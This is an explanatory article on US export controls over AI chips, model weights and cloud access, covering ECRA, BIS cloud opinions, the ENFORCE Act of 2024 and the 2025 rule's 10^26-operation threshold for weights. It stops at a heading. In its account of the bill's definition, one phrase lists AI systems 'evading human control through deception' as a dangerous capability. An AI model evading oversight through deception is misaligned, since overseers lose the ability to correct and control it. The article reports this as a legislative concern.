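# Bills extending US export controls from AI chips to model weights and remote cloud access

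## How US export controls work, and why they did not cover AI models or rented chips

Export controls are laws that require a government's permission to send certain goods, software or technical information abroad. The United States applies them to weapons and to "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022 it has applied them to the most powerful chips for training and running artificial intelligence (AI), mainly to keep those chips out of China. Controls built around shipments suit chips reasonably well because chips are physical goods. They are less suited to a trained AI model, which is a file that its holder can copy to another country without going through customs. They are even less suited to computing power, since a company that cannot buy a chip can often rent time on one over the internet.

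Since 2024 Congress has considered bills to address both problems. The ENFORCE Act would let the Commerce Department license the export of AI models, and the Remote Access Security Act would let it license foreign use of controlled chips over a network. Commerce has also acted on its own. In January 2025 it wrote a control on privately held models but never enforced it. In June 2026 it restricted two models made by the AI company Anthropic, and in November 2026 it issued a rule on data centers that serve Chinese companies. All of these measures build on or test the limits of older law that defines exports fairly narrowly.

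### The statute, the agency and the regulations

The central provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), in the U.S. Code's *Authority of the President*, requires the President to control the movement of items subject to US jurisdiction, whoever moves them. It also requires the President to control certain activities of Americans that help foreign weapons programs and foreign military, security or intelligence services. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), keeps the list of controlled items, and grants or refuses licenses. Under the licensing provisions that follow the U.S. Code's *Administration of export controls*, other federal agencies take part in licensing decisions and BIS may not charge applicants a fee. Congress also stated its view that BIS should generally decide within 30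 days.

A bill becomes law once both chambers of Congress pass the same text and the President signs it, or both chambers override a veto. But a law that only authorizes controls restricts nobody until BIS writes a rule specifying which items need a license and how it will judge applications. *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, makes this point about the remote access bill.

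### Items, and the ways they move

ECRA regulates items, which the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* chapter defines as commodities, software, and technology. Technology includes the information needed to develop, produce or use an item. The definition does not mention services, and that omission caused much of the later trouble.

An export is the shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States in any manner, which includes both e-mailing a chip design to Shanghai and shipping chips there. A reexport sends the item from one foreign country to another, such as from Singapore to China. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country, as when a Malaysian distributor sells its servers to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary.

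An export can also take place entirely within the United States. If an American firm releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the country, the law treats the release as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, a chip designer in California who shows controlled blueprints to a Chinese colleague on a work visa has, under the law, exported them to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* limits deemed exports to technology and source code, the human-readable form of a program, and excludes object code, the form that a computer runs. A release occurs only if the foreign person makes an inspection that reveals the technology or receives it through speech or writing.

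The EAR define "export" slightly more narrowly than ECRA does. The statute lists what the term "includes", which leaves room for more, while the regulations state what it "means". Companies have worked day to day with the wording in the regulations.

The EAR cover every item located in the United States and every item of US origin anywhere in the world. They also cover many foreign-made goods under two rules. Under the de minimis rule, a foreign product is covered if controlled American parts or software make up more than a set share of its value. That share is 25 percent for most destinations, including China, and 10 percent for a few embargoed countries. For some sensitive products, any American content is enough. Under the foreign direct product rule, a product can be covered because of how it was made. A chip made in Taiwan can fall under the EAR even if it has never been in the United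 States and contains nothing American, because the factory depends on equipment made with American technology. The version of this rule for AI chips gives the controls most of their practical force, since Taiwan makes most of the advanced AI chips.

Under the published exclusion, most unclassified software and technology is not subject to the EAR if its owner has made it available to the public without restrictions on passing it on.

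### When an exporter needs a license

Whether an item subject to the EAR needs a license depends first on the Commerce Control List, which gives each controlled item an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 3A090, the code for advanced AI chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components. In other codes, D stands for software and E for technology. Computers and servers containing advanced AI chips have the code 4A090, where the 4 stands for computers. Chips and servers under these two codes make up most of what BIS calls advanced computing items. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are labeled EAR99, and most EAR99 items can go to most buyers without a license.

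Whether a listed item needs a license depends on its destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and the most relevant here is Country Group D:5, which covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China. If a license is required, the exporter can apply for one or look for a license exception, a standing permission to export on stated conditions. BIS announces in advance how it will treat applications. Under a presumption of denial, it starts from refusal and the applicant has to overcome that. Under a presumption of approval, it starts from approval. Under case-by-case review, it weighs the facts without a presumption either way.

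An unlisted item can need a license too. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and institutions that face extra license requirements, and it imposes end-use controls, which depend on how the buyer will use the item. For instance, an ordinary electronic part may need a license if the seller knows it will go into a Chinese supercomputer.

"Knows" has a broad meaning here. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of terms as used in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2024) treats awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge, and that awareness can be inferred from a person's conscious disregard or willful avoidance of facts. A seller therefore cannot protect itself by declining to ask. But it has a defense if the transaction gave no sign of trouble, which makes end-use controls harder to enforce than a flat ban on a listed product.

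BIS can remove the doubt by telling a company directly that it needs a license for an export. The U.S. Code allows the Commerce Department to inform people of this requirement "individually by specific notice", which it does through an is-informed letter. The letter specifies a company and a kind of transaction, and the requirement applies from then on without any public rulemaking.

US-person controls differ from the controls above because they can apply even when no controlled item is involved. A US person here means a citizen or permanent resident anywhere in the world, a company organized under US law (including its foreign branches), or anyone in the United States. A US person may need a license to provide a service if the service supports an activity listed in ECRA. The list covers nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, foreign intelligence services, and a few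 other activities, but not training a commercial AI model.

### The chip controls of 2022 and 2023

In October 2022 BIS created new codes for AI chips and the computers containing them, required licenses for sending them to China, and added end-use controls on supercomputers and chipmaking. BIS said it was worried that China would use AI models trained on such hardware to improve its surveillance and its weapons, including weapons of mass destruction. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) simplified the technical test for a controlled chip and extended the license requirement to several dozen more countries, partly to prevent diversion. Applications for Macau and the D:5 countries faced a presumption of denial, with case-by-case review for some less powerful chips. Applications for most other destinations got a presumption of approval unless the buyer or its ultimate parent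 had its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country, so a Chinese company could not avoid the policy by ordering through a subsidiary in Singapore.

The test relies on a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which the text of ECCN 3A090 defines for a single chip as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and it makes up most of the arithmetic in AI. The formula multiplies by 2 because chipmakers' data sheets conventionally count each multiply-accumulate as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers involved. A chip that can do 500 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 2 × 500 × 16 = 16,000. If a chip's TPP differs by bit length, the highest value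 counts. The main threshold in the 2023 rule was 4,800, with a lower one for chips with high performance for their area. TPP also adds up across machines, so a data center with 1,000 of the chips in this example has a TPP of 16 million.

### One developer, four routes

Suppose a developer in Shanghai wanted American AI capability in 2024. The obvious way to get it was to buy chips, but any chip above the thresholds needed a license, which BIS would refuse by default. The foreign direct product rule also blocked purchases of these chips from factories in Taiwan. The developer could still buy chips below the thresholds.

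It might instead try to get hold of a finished American model. It would need the model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, which together with the code to run them make up the working model. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, so the published exclusion generally kept these models outside the EAR. Most leading American companies sell access to closed-weight models, whose weights stay on the company's own servers.

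Sending closed weights to Shanghai would have been an export, since it meant transmitting a file out of the country. But the Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that no ECCN covered weights before the 2025 rule (Fable is one of the two Anthropic models that Commerce restricted in 2026). Weights therefore seem to have been EAR99, and an American company could have sold a copy to the Shanghai developer without a license, provided that the buyer was not on the Entity List and the seller knew of no forbidden end use. Commercial self-interest protected the weights, because a company that sells access to a model has good reason to keep the file to itself.

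The remaining two routes move neither the chip nor the file. The developer could rent computing power from a cloud company, which is called infrastructure as a service (IaaS). It would upload its own code and data, train its own model on chips in someone else's data center, and download the result. This is the main case of what the bills call remote access, meaning a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location. The developer could also use hosted model access, sending prompts to an American company's model on that company's servers and receiving answers without ever getting the weights.

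Neither required a license, except in the special cases described below. According to Latham & Watkins, the rules after 2022 stopped shipments of chips to countries of concern but generally did not stop companies from those countries from using the chips remotely, whether the chips were in the United States or in another country that could receive them without a license. The developer could lawfully rent a thousand controlled chips in Virginia, even though it could not have a single one delivered to Shanghai.

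### Why BIS did not treat renting as exporting

This outcome goes back to a January 2009 letter from BIS. A company had asked how the EAR applied to "grid and cloud computing", then a new business in which customers stored data or ran programs on somebody else's machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) replied that supplying computing capacity is a service not subject to the EAR, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". If the provider also sent the customer controlled software, or manuals and technical help that were not publicly available, only that part would be subject to the EAR.

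In the letter, BIS then considered who exports the results when a foreign customer downloads them. It reasoned that the customer gets the main benefit of the transaction, which makes it the party in interest. But the regulations require an exporter to be a person in the United States, and the customer is abroad. The provider is in the United States, but it is not the exporter unless it acts as the customer's agent. So when the Shanghai developer trains a model in Virginia and downloads the weights, a file leaves the country and neither party fits the definition of its exporter. This gap probably seemed harmless when the files were stored data and the output of routine programs.

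One part of the letter shows that the EAR already limited remote use. A license exception for computers, called APP, let companies ship powerful machines abroad on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not get access to them, "either physically or computationally". The company argued that a cloud service spreads work over many machines at once, so nobody can tell which customer is using which machine. BIS accepted this and held that the condition did not apply where providers could not distinguish access to individual systems. BIS relied on this practical difficulty and did not suggest that it lacked the power to attach a condition on remote use to the export of hardware.

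Cloud companies also did not have to ask about a customer's nationality, because the service was not subject to the EAR. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) observed that BIS was still the only main US export agency that had issued formal guidance on cloud computing.

In January 2011, BIS issued a second opinion, on deemed exports. Cloud companies employ foreign engineers in the United States who may be able to see customers' controlled data. BIS concluded that a provider does not need deemed export licenses for those staff, because it is not the exporter of the data customers keep on its network.

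The opinion that matters most for hosted AI models came in November 2014. It concerned online stores where customers use applications on the server instead of downloading them. Some of the applications contained encryption that certain foreign governments could not receive without a license. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), those governments could use the same software on a US server without a license. The user sends data to the server, which processes it and returns the results. Because the program never moves, "there is no export of software". BIS added that there might be an export of technology in such a case, but did not say when.

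The Export Law Blog post *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* called this a literalist view of what exporting software means. Its example was a foreign user running Adobe Photoshop on an American server, who gets what a buyer of the installed program gets, apart from a slight lag on a poor connection. The criticism has some force, because if a control is meant to deny someone a capability, it is odd for its reach to depend on where the program runs. But the literal reading is easier for businesses to apply, since they can more readily tell whether they have sent a file than what a customer has gained from using one. Latham & Watkins credits the 2014 opinion with letting the hosted software industry grow without having to treat each customer interaction as a possible export.

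A hosted AI model fits the 2014 pattern closely. As the essay in the Harvard Law Review points out, the user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. BIS had also explained in a 2016 rule that the mere possibility of access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. A second change that year lets companies keep controlled software or technology on a foreign server without exporting it, if they encrypt it from end to end to a set standard and do not intentionally store it in a D:5 country. Anyone who hands over the password or decryption key, knowing that this will release the contents, needs the same permission as they would to send the contents themselves.

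All three opinions responded to particular companies about particular facts and were not written as general rules for the cloud. The 2009 letter warns that different facts may bring different obligations. Cloud services also remained subject to some controls. According to the 2009 letter, the US-person controls still apply if a provider knows that its service will directly assist work on missiles or on chemical or biological weapons, and Treasury Department sanctions may separately require a license for some customers.

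BIS later relied on these exceptions. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) describes 2025 guidance in which BIS warned that giving customers access to advanced chips for training AI models could require a license if the training might serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China or another D:5 country. The restriction still depends on how the customer intends to use the model and what the provider knows about it, so the guidance changed little for a Chinese company training an ordinary commercial model. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), renting remained possible until the rule of November 2026 narrowed the effect of the old opinions.

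## The ENFORCE Act of 2024: power to license exports of AI systems

In May 2024, four members of the House of Representatives introduced the ENFORCE Act, numbered H.R. 8315, to give BIS explicit power over exports of AI models. The name is short for *Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports Act* (2024). The lead sponsor, Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which handles export control bills. The other sponsors were John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican who chaired the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party; Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, that committee's senior Democrat; and Susan Wild, a Pennsylvania Democrat.

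The bill, only a few pages long, never became law. It would have added a definition of dangerous AI systems to ECRA, let the President require licenses from Americans who export such systems or work on them, and changed one exception in the law on emergency economic powers.

### Which AI systems the bill covered

The bill defined an "artificial intelligence system" as any software or hardware implementation of AI, and explicitly included model weights. This addressed a doubt about existing law, under which a lawyer could argue that weights, as lists of numbers, are not commodities, software or technology.

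The new powers would have applied mainly to "covered" AI systems. An interim definition, which would have taken effect on the day the bill became law, included any system that "exhibits, or could foreseeably be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to US national security and foreign policy. The bill's examples of such tasks were making it much easier to design or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in a wide range of targets, and evading human control through deception.

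Safeguards did not exclude a model from the definition. A programming model trained to refuse requests for attack code would still be covered if it could find and exploit software flaws. It would also be covered if it lacked that ability but someone could foreseeably add it with further training. Even an untested model would be covered if one could reasonably expect it to have the ability, and one ground for expecting this was "technical similarity" to models in which such abilities had emerged unexpectedly.

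The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, pointed out in *Markup of H.R. 8315, the ENFORCE Act* (2024) that much of this language came from Executive Order 14110, President Biden's October 2023 order on AI. The order required developers of "dual-use foundation models" to report to the government. Its definition was narrower than the bill's, covering only models that had at least tens of billions of parameters, were trained on broad data, and were useful in many contexts. It also required that a model could "easily" be modified to be dangerous, while the bill says "foreseeably". A small, specialized model for designing proteins could therefore have met the bill's test but not the order's.

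A capability test targets what the government worries about, but model developers have no formula for "serious risk" comparable to the one chipmakers use to calculate a chip's TPP from its specifications. BIS avoided this problem in its 2025 rule by setting a threshold for the computing power used in training.

The bill's examples did not set an outer limit either, because the words "such as by" introduce them, as ACLU (2024) and three other civil-liberties and technology groups noted in a letter mostly about the publication of models. The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, worried in *AI Export Controls* that the definition might cover face recognition software, which both shops and armies use. That seems unlikely, since the software is very different from the bill's examples and would still have to pose a serious risk. The think tank's concern about unfinished models was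 more plausible. A developer might have had to treat a model as covered early in development, just because it resembled a riskier one.

It is unclear how much the interim definition would have mattered in the long run, because Commerce was supposed to replace it. The bill gave the Secretary of Commerce 365 days to issue a final definition after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy. The Secretary would then update it "as necessary". If the Secretary missed the deadline, the interim definition would have stayed in force. The final definition did not have to keep any of the interim tests. The Secretary only had to consider "technical and non-technical factors", including those that would best promote national security. Commerce could therefore have adopted a computing threshold, limited the definition to closed-weight models, or widened it considerably without returning to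 Congress.

### Licenses for exports and for Americans' work

The main licensing clause would have let the President require US persons, wherever they were, to get a Commerce license before exporting or reexporting a covered AI system, or transferring one within a foreign country. The clause extended to "items that are not subject to control under this subchapter", which goes further than adding an entry to the Commerce Control List. Read literally, it could cover a model that an American company had built entirely abroad and that contained nothing to bring it under the EAR. A foreign company that reexported an American model would have been subject only to ECRA's existing reexport rules.

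A companion clause covered "the performance of services" relating to a covered system and activities that "may support", among other things, its development, production, use or operation. This would have greatly extended the US-person controls. An American engineer at a commercial AI lab in Beijing generally needed no license under ECRA's existing list of activities, but the bill would have let BIS require one if the lab was building a covered system. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's summary gave a milder example, in which BIS could make leading American labs carry out security checks before collaborating with labs linked to the Chinese military.

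The reference to services may have been the most important part of the bill, although the committee's summary does not discuss its effect on hosted models. BIS had concluded in 2014 that a foreign customer who uses software on an American server does not receive an export of that software, but the companion clause applied even without an export. An American company whose model answers prompts from Shanghai is arguably supporting the "use" of that model and performing a service related to it. If so, the ENFORCE Act would have let BIS require licenses for transfers of weights and also for hosted access, which is a far bigger business.

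Both clauses also applied to "emerging and foundational technologies", a category that Congress created in ECRA in 2018. Under section 1758 of that law, several agencies together identify technologies that are essential to national security and that older controls have missed, and Commerce then controls their export. The bill would have added US-person controls and the licensing of support and services for anything identified this way. This part was not limited to AI and could have applied to work on quantum computers, for example.

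The drafting left some doubt about whether AI systems had to go through the section 1758 process. One section of the bill gives the President power over "specific covered artificial intelligence systems and emerging and foundational technologies" that the agencies have identified as essential. That condition could apply to both categories or only to emerging and foundational technologies. The licensing section lists covered AI systems separately, with no such condition. This matters because the section 1758 process includes a period for public comment and requires the agencies to consider whether the technology is being developed abroad and how controls would affect American research.

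The bill's last section amended the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the President restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. The President may not use IEEPA to block information or informational materials, such as books and films, unless they are separately subject to certain export controls. IEEPA still identified those controls by citing sections of the Export Administration Act of 1979, which ECRA had replaced. The bill changed the citation to section 1754 of ECRA.

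The committee's summary presented this as an update, which it mostly was, but the new text dropped a limit. The older text counted foreign policy controls only if they promoted nonproliferation or antiterrorism. The bill also put its new licensing power in Section 1754. If Commerce had used that power to require licenses for a model, the developer would have had trouble arguing that the weights were informational material beyond the reach of the President's emergency powers.

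The licensing clauses use the word "may", so they would have allowed the government to require licenses without obliging it to do so. Companies with covered systems would have had no new duties on the day the bill became law, and the executive branch's only new duty would have been to write and maintain the final definition. Lawyers at the firm Snell & Wilmer still expected BIS to use the power. In *The ENFORCE Act*, Johnson, Galan and colleagues (2024) reasoned that because BIS had in 2022 imposed novel restrictions on Americans' involvement with advanced chips in China, it would probably do the same for AI systems once it had the authority.

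### A 43–3 vote, and no successor so far

The bill moved quickly at first. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Full Committee Markup Notice* (2024) scheduled it for May 22, two weeks after its introduction, and the committee approved it that day by 43 votes to 3. According to LegiScan's *US HB8315* (2024), the committee amended the bill before approving it, and the bill eventually had eight Republican and four Democratic sponsors.

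In September 2024 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act during "China Week", a run of votes on China bills. In their *Coalition Letter* (2024), the technology policy think tank Foundation for American Innovation and several allied groups urged the House to pass the ENFORCE Act next. The full House never voted on it, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

Nobody appears to have reintroduced the ENFORCE Act in the Congress of 2025–26, or to have introduced another bill with its licensing power over AI models. The closest bill in subject is H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the Foreign Affairs Committee approved in April 2026. It concerns distillation, in which a developer sends a model huge numbers of prompts and trains its own model on the answers. According to Congress Docket's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026),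 the bill is meant to stop foreign adversaries from extracting key technical features of closed-source American models. FDD Action, the advocacy arm of the think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, explains in its *Action Alert* (2026) that the bill would create a public list of "AI Model Extraction Attackers" and make them eligible for the Entity List and for sanctions. H.R. 8283 would therefore punish foreign companies for taking a model's capabilities, but it would not require American companies to seek permission before supplying them, as the ENFORCE Act would have.

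McCaul himself turned to how BIS runs its licensing. His bill, H.R. 8284, would set a presumption of denial for exports of sensitive technology, according to his office's *McCaul Advocates for Stronger Export Controls at Foreign Affairs Committee Markup* (2026). FDD Action says the bill would also have several agencies review is-informed letters. The Foundation for American Innovation had also turned to other bills, asking Congress in *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime* to include three on chips and chipmaking equipment in the annual defense bill.

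Some members wanted to sell more American AI abroad. In April 2026 the Foreign Affairs Committee voted 37 to 7 for the *Full AI Stack Export Promotion Act* (WTFVote, 2026), whose official purpose is to "facilitate the export" of American AI systems and hardware. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working on a power to block unsafe models. That power would apply to models within the US, even if no one exported them.

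### Could an American company sell its best model to China?

The sponsors' central argument was that BIS could block exports of the chips used to make powerful AI systems but had no "clear legal authority" over the systems themselves. The committee warned in its summary that a top American company could sell its most powerful system to China without applying for a license. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Bipartisan Coalition Introduces Monumental Bill*, Krishnamoorthi argued that the government lacked the authority to stop the Chinese Communist Party, its military and the companies they control from acquiring AI systems that could help with cyberattacks.

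The warning about a sale was broadly correct in May 2024, because no ECCN covered model weights. But that did not mean BIS lacked the power to require a license. BIS routinely adds items to the control list, and ECRA already gave it authority over dual-use software and technology. The American Action Forum acknowledged this authority, though it agreed that the framework for AI was unclear. BIS could also have used the section 1758 process for emerging technologies.

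Two other sources supported the "unclear authority" view, for slightly different reasons. The Snell & Wilmer lawyers wrote only that BIS "arguably" lacked authority over AI systems. Foundation for American Innovation's *The ENFORCE Act Secures America's AI Leadership in the Race against China* (2024) attributed the problem to model weights, which capture what a neural network can do but look nothing like traditional software. This is a fair point about classification but a less convincing reason to think weights escape ECRA entirely, since the law's definition of technology includes the information needed to use an item.

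BIS evidently thought it already had enough power. In January 2025 it wrote a control on closed model weights under the existing statute, and in June 2026 Commerce used an is-informed letter to require export licenses for two Anthropic models. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, calls the latter the first direct application of US export controls to model weights. But an agency can be wrong about its own authority, and a company challenging either measure would have had a harder time if Congress had named model weights in ECRA. That may be the best remaining argument for this part of the bill.

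BIS could already use the Entity List to restrict sales to dangerous buyers, and its end-use and US-person controls covered anyone who knowingly helped a foreign weapons program. The sponsors therefore overstated their case when they claimed that BIS had "no way" to respond to dangerous sales or to Americans working in Chinese labs. The bill would have given BIS new authority over commercial work, where the existing controls left a gap. For example, a Chinese company might build a general-purpose model for ordinary customers that turned out to be good at hacking, and an American could help build it without supporting any activity on ECRA's list.

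Some of the sponsors' reassurances also had little support in the text. The sponsors promised in a press release that the bill would give BIS no authority over existing systems, but the interim definition does not exempt them. The promise would have held only if no existing system had the listed capabilities or could foreseeably acquire them. At the committee vote, House Foreign Affairs Committee chairman McCaul said the bill was about "closed AI systems" and would leave open-source models alone, but the text does not distinguish between the two. However, another supporter, writing in City Journal's *Keeping American AI on the Cutting Edge*, counted the free availability of Meta's Llama weights among the loopholes the bill would close.

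### Would licensing work, and whom would it help?

The Foundation for American Innovation defended the bill as a modest clarification. It argued that the bill imposed no new controls, concerned only the most advanced dual-use systems, and settled that BIS's authority extended to their weights. It also argued that the best models would soon cost billions of dollars to produce but almost nothing to move across a border, so a single transfer could give away an enormous investment.

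The economic argument is a good reason to control weights, but the think tank's description understates the bill's scope. A bill that only clarified BIS's authority over weights would not have needed the clauses on services, Americans' work or emerging technologies. The think tank also said the controls applied to "foreign entities of concern", but the text contains no such limit. BIS could have required licenses to export a covered model to Canada. It probably would not have wanted to, but that limit would have come from BIS and its final definition.

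SIIA opposed the bill, although it accepted that the bill only authorized licensing. Its letter to the committee expressed "grave concerns" on several grounds, including the nature of AI systems. SIIA argued that traditional software comes in finished versions, while AI systems are "constantly learning and adapting" and engineers keep fine-tuning them. For the same reason, it rejected a comparison with encryption software, which BIS has controlled for decades. It added that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an expert body set up by Congress, had recommended controls on chips and chipmaking equipment in 2020 and 2021, but not on models.

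This description did not fit most of the models at issue. The weights of a typical language model do not change while people use it. They change when the developer trains it further, which produces a new version that the developer can name, test and submit for a license. BIS also regulates other software that companies update often. Companies export much commercial encryption software under a license exception, with classification and reporting duties, and do not apply for a license for each update. The commission's advice is also of limited use here because the commission reported before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, at a time when few people thought a foreign military might want to buy a finished model.

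The part of this objection that holds up is about workload. Companies release new versions every few months and often make many variants of each. If several agencies had to review every one, the license for a model might arrive after its successor had come out. SIIA was also right that in 2024 there was no agreed way to measure the risks in the bill's definition, which was a problem because applying the definition depended on measuring them. A final definition based on training compute would have eased that problem, but it would also have covered some harmless models and missed some dangerous ones.

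SIIA's other main argument, which came first in its letter, was that licensing would delay or restrict American releases, and customers would turn to foreign companies that faced fewer demands for safety and transparency. SIIA said other governments might then favor their own firms, and the United States would lose influence over how the world governs AI.

In their September letter, the Foundation for American Innovation and its allies replied that controls and leadership go together. They pointed to satellites and advanced AI chips, where the United States leads under relatively strict controls, and to solar panels and electric vehicles, whose makers sold freely to China and lost their designs to Chinese competitors. The comparison does not settle much, because governments tend to control technologies in which their companies already lead, and subsidies contributed greatly to China's success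 in solar panels. Satellites are a particularly weak example because Congress loosened the rules on them in a law signed in January 2013, after American manufacturers had complained for years about lost sales.

The competitive harm would have depended on how BIS used the bill. American companies with closed models earn most of their foreign revenue from hosted access and seldom give customers the weights, so a license requirement limited to sending weights to China would have cost them little. If BIS had used the services clause to require licenses for hosted access in many countries, it could have delayed each new model for a large share of its users, and SIIA's warning would have been much more serious.

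SIIA wanted Congress to wait for the reporting process under Executive Order 14110 and for the new US AI Safety Institute to develop ways of testing models. It repeated its opposition in *Congressional AI Priorities in the 118th Congress* (2024), which it sent to congressional leaders that October. President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025. By then, BIS had published its own control on closed model weights.

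## The 2025 rule on closed model weights

On January 15, 2025, five days before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which became known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule put AI model weights on the Commerce Control List for the first time, under a new code, ECCN 4E091. The E stands for technology, so by choosing this code BIS decided for itself that weights fit one of ECRA's three kinds of item. The rule also shows in detail how BIS might have used the power that the ENFORCE Act would have confirmed.

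Most of the rule was about chips. It required a license to send advanced AI chips anywhere, but companies based in 18 allied countries and territories could mostly keep buying without applying for one. China and the other D:5 countries remained under a presumption of denial. Every other country, including India and Switzerland, got a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 49,000 chips with a TPP of 16,000 each. Small orders needed no license, and data center operators that passed a security review could get larger allowances. BIS set those allowances about a year behind what it thought the most advanced training would require. The chip caps were meant to stop most countries from training a leading model themselves, and the control on weights to stop them from getting a copy of an American one.

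### Counting to 10^26

ECCN 4E091 covers the parameters, or weights, of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations. Operations are the individual calculations in the model's initial training and any later training, such as fine-tuning. Collecting and preparing the data does not count.

A technical note in the rule shows how to estimate the total. Suppose a simple model has N parameters. To process one piece of training data, it performs one multiply-accumulate per parameter, which counts as two operations, or 2N in all. The training program then works backward through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes another 4N. Each piece of data therefore costs 6N operations, and D pieces cost

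operations = 6 × N × D

For a language model, D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these N is the number of active parameters. A few hypothetical models show where the line falls:

| Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations | License needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion | 42 trillion | 1.008 × 10^26 | Yes |
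| 400 billion | 40 trillion | 9.6 × 10^25 | No |
| 200 billion | 42 trillion | 5.04 × 10^25 | No |
| 200 billion | 84 trillion | 1.008 × 10^26 | Yes |

For comparison, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that training Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens of training data. The first model in the table is about the same size but has 2.7 times as much data.

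Further training can raise a model above the threshold. If the developer of the second model fine-tuned it on another 2 trillion tokens, the total would rise by 4.8 × 10^24 operations to 1.008 × 10^26. The fine-tuned weights would then need a license, though the original weights still would not.

The rule also counted some of the operations behind synthetic data, which is training data generated by another AI model. If more than 10 percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add all the operations used to train that model.

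This could have the odd result of requiring a license for a small model but not for the larger, probably more capable model used to train it. Suppose a company trains a large closed model with 9 × 10^25 operations, then uses its answers to train a small one with 2 × 10^25. The large model stays below the threshold, but the small one needs a license because its total includes the large model's operations and comes to at least 1.1 × 10^26. Without some provision like this, though, a company could have moved much of a controlled model's ability into a model trained with less computing and exported that without a license.

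### Published weights and weaker closed models

The control did not apply to published weights, which the EAR already excluded from its scope. BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations at the time, and judged that the benefits of open release outweighed the risks "for now".

A company could also fine-tune a published model and keep the result private without a license, as long as the added training did not exceed 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the training operations, whichever was higher. (The rule's introduction gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25, but the regulation itself says 2.5.) If an open-weight model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train, a company that added 2 × 10^25 would have a model above the 10^26 threshold but would still be exempt. A company that added 3 × 10^25 would lose the exemption. For smaller open-weight models the limit made no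 difference, because the total would stay below 10^26 anyway.

The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if they could download a better one. The exemption depended on training compute rather than a direct comparison of the models' abilities. A closed model was exempt if it was trained with fewer operations than a developer would need, using the most efficient published methods, to match the best open-weight model on an aggregate of common benchmarks. If matching it took 3 × 10^26 operations, for example, the threshold for closed models would effectively rise to that number. It would not fall again if training later became more efficient.

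This exemption worked well only if open-weight models improved through more computing power rather than better methods. If developers could match the best open-weight model with only 5 × 10^25 operations, the threshold would stay at 10^26. A closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would then need a license even if it scored worse than the free alternative, though BIS thought a license was pointless in that case.

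To establish that a model qualified, companies had to rely on BIS guidance or on a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask BIS to classify the model.

### Models trained in other countries

A control only on exports from the United States would not have covered a company that trained its model in Finland or Malaysia. BIS therefore wrote a foreign direct product rule that, in effect, treated weights as a product of the data center and chips used to train them. The rule applied to closed weights above the threshold if the developer had trained them outside the United States on advanced computing items subject to the EAR.

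The rule extended American law unusually far. A French company might train a model in Finland on chips made in Taiwan. The chips could be subject to the EAR because the factory used American technology, and the weights would then be subject to the EAR because they were trained on those chips. The company would need a US license to send the weights to a customer in Brazil. It could not avoid this requirement by first fine-tuning or compressing the model on other hardware. The rule would not have covered weights trained entirely on hardware outside the EAR.

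Under BIS's 2009 letter, when a foreign customer downloaded its results from a cloud company in the United States, neither counted as the exporter. The 2025 rule did not settle who the exporter was, but it made the transaction riskier for the cloud company. If a company based outside the United States and the 18 allies rented computing power to train a model above the threshold, the provider had to treat this as a warning sign. It was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights and, if so, apply for a license or tell the customer to get one. A provider that did nothing might have aided and abetted a violation.

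### Who could receive the weights

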